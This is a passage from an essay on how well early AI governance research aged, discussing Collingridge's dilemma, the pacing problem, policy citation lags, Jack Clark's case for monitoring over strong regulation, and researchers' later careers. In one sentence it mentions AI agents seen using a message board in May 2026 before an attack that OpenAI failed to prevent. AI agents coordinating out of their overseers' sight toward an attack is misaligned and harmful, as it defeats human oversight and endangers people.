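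That advice is good but hard to follow. Hwang named progress in one-shot and transfer learning as such signs, but GPT-3 brought both and also increased the need for chips. Anyone watching for these signs in 2020 could have dropped the premise about chips just as it was becoming most useful.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Scholars of technology had described much of this trouble decades earlier. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can control a technology most easily in its early stages, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because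 a young technology is still changing and its effects show only once people have built it into products and used it widely.

GPT-2 is a good example of the dilemma. OpenAI could still withhold the model in February 2019, but its only evidence of what might go wrong was samples of text. By the time a website with ties to Russia was using language models for propaganda, anyone could download a better model than GPT-2.

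Collingridge's dilemma concerns a technology that people can identify, even if they do not know its effects. Governance researchers in 2018 also did not know which kind of AI they would have to govern. More study of the harms of face recognition would have been worthwhile, but they would have learned little from it about chatbots.

Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work, including his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, technologies that tolerate mistakes, and several technical options kept open. Structured access meets the first aim, unlike releasing a model's weights.

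He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialized and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has developed in the opposite direction. This concentration makes society dependent on a few companies, as he feared, but it also lets governments count and restrict chips. Following his advice on this point would mean giving up part of the case for governing AI through computing power.

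Genus and Stirling read Collingridge as saying that people could avoid big mistakes with a new technology, even before they understood it, by studying similar decisions about other technologies. Leung's thesis used the history of cryptography in this way, and more such history was available. *Advanced AI Governance* notes that American officials in the Cold War struggled to update export controls on powerful computers as hardware improved. Lawmakers who set compute thresholds in the 2020s have had a similar problem, although better algorithms are now a large part of the cause.

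Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology was speeding up while lawmaking, if anything, slowed down, leaving some problems under outdated rules and others under none. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he described existing regulation as concerned with safety and efficacy, and ill-suited to questions of privacy or autonomy. ChatGPT would have faced both outdated and missing rules under the 2021 draft, which required OpenAI to tell users they were talking to a machine but set no rules for the underlying model.

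*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in several rounds, to explore the future of European AI policy. Most of the experts thought that over the next decade AI would develop faster than governments could regulate it, and they considered this very undesirable.

Slow procedure does not explain every case in the table. Dafoe could have revised his agenda quickly, and a published premise can go out of date simply because nobody returns to it. In 2021, the EU Council presidency circulated a new text within months of the first warning, but the text exempted general-purpose AI, so speed was not the EU's main difficulty. Reuel and Undheim's adaptive governance would let officials change rules faster, but they would still have to recognize which premise had failed and draw the right conclusion.

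### What later researchers kept

The 2023 literature review *Advanced AI Governance* shows which earlier work researchers still considered relevant after the rise of large language models. It lists publication norms among the ways laboratories can cooperate, and chokepoints in the chip supply among the levers available to industry. It includes Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument under warning signs, and Drexler's comprehensive AI services under possible forms of advanced AI. It also keeps the division of AI risks into accidents, misuse and structure, and the study of how states, firms and researchers shape a strategic technology.

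Dafoe's asset-decision model is a theory of how AI governance research helps. Researchers first build up assets, such as worked-out policies, technical findings and networks of people. These assets then inform important decisions, perhaps much later. If the theory is right, a paper can be useful long after its forecasts have failed.

Inclusion in the review is weak evidence of quality, because the review selects broadly and does not endorse what it includes. It estimates that it captures at most about 70 percent of the work on many of its questions. It also reports that researchers had put more organized work into describing the problem than into drafting concrete policies, so early proposals may look less durable partly because there were fewer of them.

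Citation counts would be a more objective measure, but nobody seems to have published them for AI policy papers. The nearest evidence concerns AI research. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined the references in about 300,000 papers. The average age of references in AI papers fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. It hardly changed elsewhere in computer science and rose in several other sciences. In research on language processing, the share of references at least ten years old fell from 14 percent to under 4 percent.

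Young references do not prove that older work is wrong, because most of the literature available to cite was recent. The number of language-processing papers in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold over the period. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) also finds younger references in language processing than in any other field it covers, with a mean age of 9.4 years compared with 14.9 in history. This difference does not necessarily mean that historians are better at recognizing lasting work, since their sources have had longer to accumulate.

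Policymakers read research much later than researchers do. *Overton* (2022), a study of a database of policy documents, finds that the research cited in those documents is about ten years old on average. *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow* (2023) finds that a paper is most likely to receive its first policy citation between five and seven years after publication. If AI governance followed this pattern, Dafoe's agenda would have been most likely to enter policy documents between 2023 and 2025, at least three years after GPT-3 undercut its premise about specialized systems.

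These figures cover all fields, and AI policy can move faster. The American export controls of October 2022 came only 21 months after CSET published its two supply-chain studies. But a typical delay of five years would be longer than most of the intervals in the table, so the technology will probably have changed by the time officials read research written for governments.

### Clark's advice and the case against it

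After reviewing the GPT-2 forecasts, Clark concluded that "a little goes a long way" in policy. He thinks it is better to promote a couple of ideas that would be good in every future than to design many ideas for one particular future. People who correctly foresee a danger still tend to misjudge its timing and severity, and those mistakes matter when they use the danger to justify a law today.

Clark's other reason is that he expects governments to keep whatever authority they receive, so he wants to be very careful about granting it. He cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, since it appears to have discouraged building reactors in the United States. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open models or pause development worldwide, though he admitted that he might be wrong. He was then working at Anthropic, which such rules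 would have affected directly.

Clark's main example of a policy that would be useful however AI develops is for governments to monitor what AI can do and how it spreads. Much disagreement about AI policy comes from different beliefs about how fast particular abilities are improving, and measuring them helps whichever belief is right. He has promoted government monitoring in testimony to Congress and in calls for more funding for NIST, the American standards agency.

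Monitoring has a good record so far. The British and American institutes that test models survived changes of government and name, and they were as useful for agents as for chatbots. The Trump administration repealed Biden's reporting rule but set up its own classified tests in 2026.

The best objection to Clark's advice is that a policy acceptable in every future has to be mild enough for the one in which AI turns out to be fairly harmless, and may then be far too weak for the one in which it is dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability of the dangerous future, $B$ the extra harm that a strong measure would prevent there, and $C$ the cost of having the measure in any case. The strong measure is worthwhile if

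$$pB > C$$

Clark argues that enthusiasts overestimate $p$ and forget that $C$ includes a political backlash and powers that governments will not give back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, believes that AI more intelligent than people would kill everyone, which makes $B$ enormous. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier development, and if it is right, survival would outweigh almost any harm from doing so. Clark praised MIRI for stating its aim clearly. He also conceded part of the objection, writing that if scaling continues to produce new abilities, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions".

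Events since 2024 partly support each side. Trump canceled Biden's order less than 15 months after it was issued, so governments do sometimes give up power over AI. But when American officials decided in June 2026 that they had to restrict a model, Congress had not passed a law for doing so, so they improvised with export controls. A carefully drafted licensing law might have been better than this improvisation, even for people who dislike licensing. By then, Dario Amodei, who runs the company Clark works for, had written that government should be able to block dangerous models.

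Monitoring is also compatible with strong measures, since an official who wants to block dangerous models needs a way to identify them. But monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May 2026, and the company still failed to prevent the attack in July.

### Crick's verdict on his own paper

Few researchers have publicly checked their early work on AI policy. The British academic Tom Crick is an exception. He was one of more than fifty contributors to a 2019 paper on the challenges of AI for business, government, health care and education. In *Seven years of AI research* (2026), he recalls that most public anxiety at the time of the paper was about automation and jobs.

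Crick thinks the paper was right to treat AI as a socio-technical system, in which technology, institutions and people change together. He admits that he and his co-authors did not fully foresee how quickly AI would move from specialist software into ordinary work. Many institutions had to adapt in months rather than the years they might have expected. They had already had a warning in 2020, when public services adopted digital tools very quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and oversight lagged behind.

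As in the table, a broad concept survived but an assumption about pace did not. The concept is so broad, though, that it is hard to imagine what could have contradicted it. Crick is also judging his own work, so his admission of what he missed is more informative than his claim that the framing held.

Another of his papers, written with many others and published in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, collected views on what ChatGPT meant for different professions. He describes it as a shared reference point when universities and governments had almost nothing substantive to consult. He adds that papers written that quickly "identify questions more reliably than they answer them". By this standard, a paper can succeed even if it dates within a year, as long as it reaches people when they need it.

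### The limits of seven cases

Cases picked in hindsight tend to involve premises that events have tested, and dramatic failures are the easiest to remember. Dafoe's questions about ideal governance are missing from the table because nothing has tested them. The median of 26 months therefore describes only these seven premises and is not an estimate for the whole field.

A fairer study would start from a list of research that existed before the outcomes were known, such as the little over ten research outputs GovAI produced in 2018. Researchers could extract the premises from all of them. People who did not know the study's purpose could then sort the premises into claims about form, inputs or incentives before anyone scored the results.

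Seven cases are also too few to separate the three explanations from one another. A work can concern technical form or not, make a specific proposal or not, and assume one future or several, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations, more than the number of cases. The cases are not independent either. GPT-3 or ChatGPT tested six of the seven premises, so much of the table reflects a single surprise, the success of scaled language models. Another surprise might favor different kinds of work.

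The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In March 2023, the same table would have listed goal-seeking agents as a clear failure and governance through chips as a clear success. By December 2026, both verdicts needed revising. A researcher who stopped studying agents in 2023 because events had weakened the premise would have regretted it within about three years.

### The people the research trained

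The texts of the early work may also be a poor measure of its influence. *Advanced AI Governance* describes a model by the researcher Ben Garfinkel in which researchers can influence AI by becoming decision-makers or getting close to them. Several early researchers did this. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Saif Khan went from studying chip supply chains at CSET to the White House National Security Council and the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind, and Clark helped to found Anthropic.

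These careers are evidence of influence, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the research. Able people with an early interest in AI might have reached similar positions anyway, and nobody has compared them with a similar group who studied something else. Holding a position also does not guarantee success. Helen Toner of CSET was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she had lost her seat by the end of the month.

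People have an advantage over papers because they can change their minds. Clark helped announce GPT-2 in 2019 and was publicly criticizing his own forecasts five years later. But officials could also spread mistakes if they kept relying on what they had learned in 2018.
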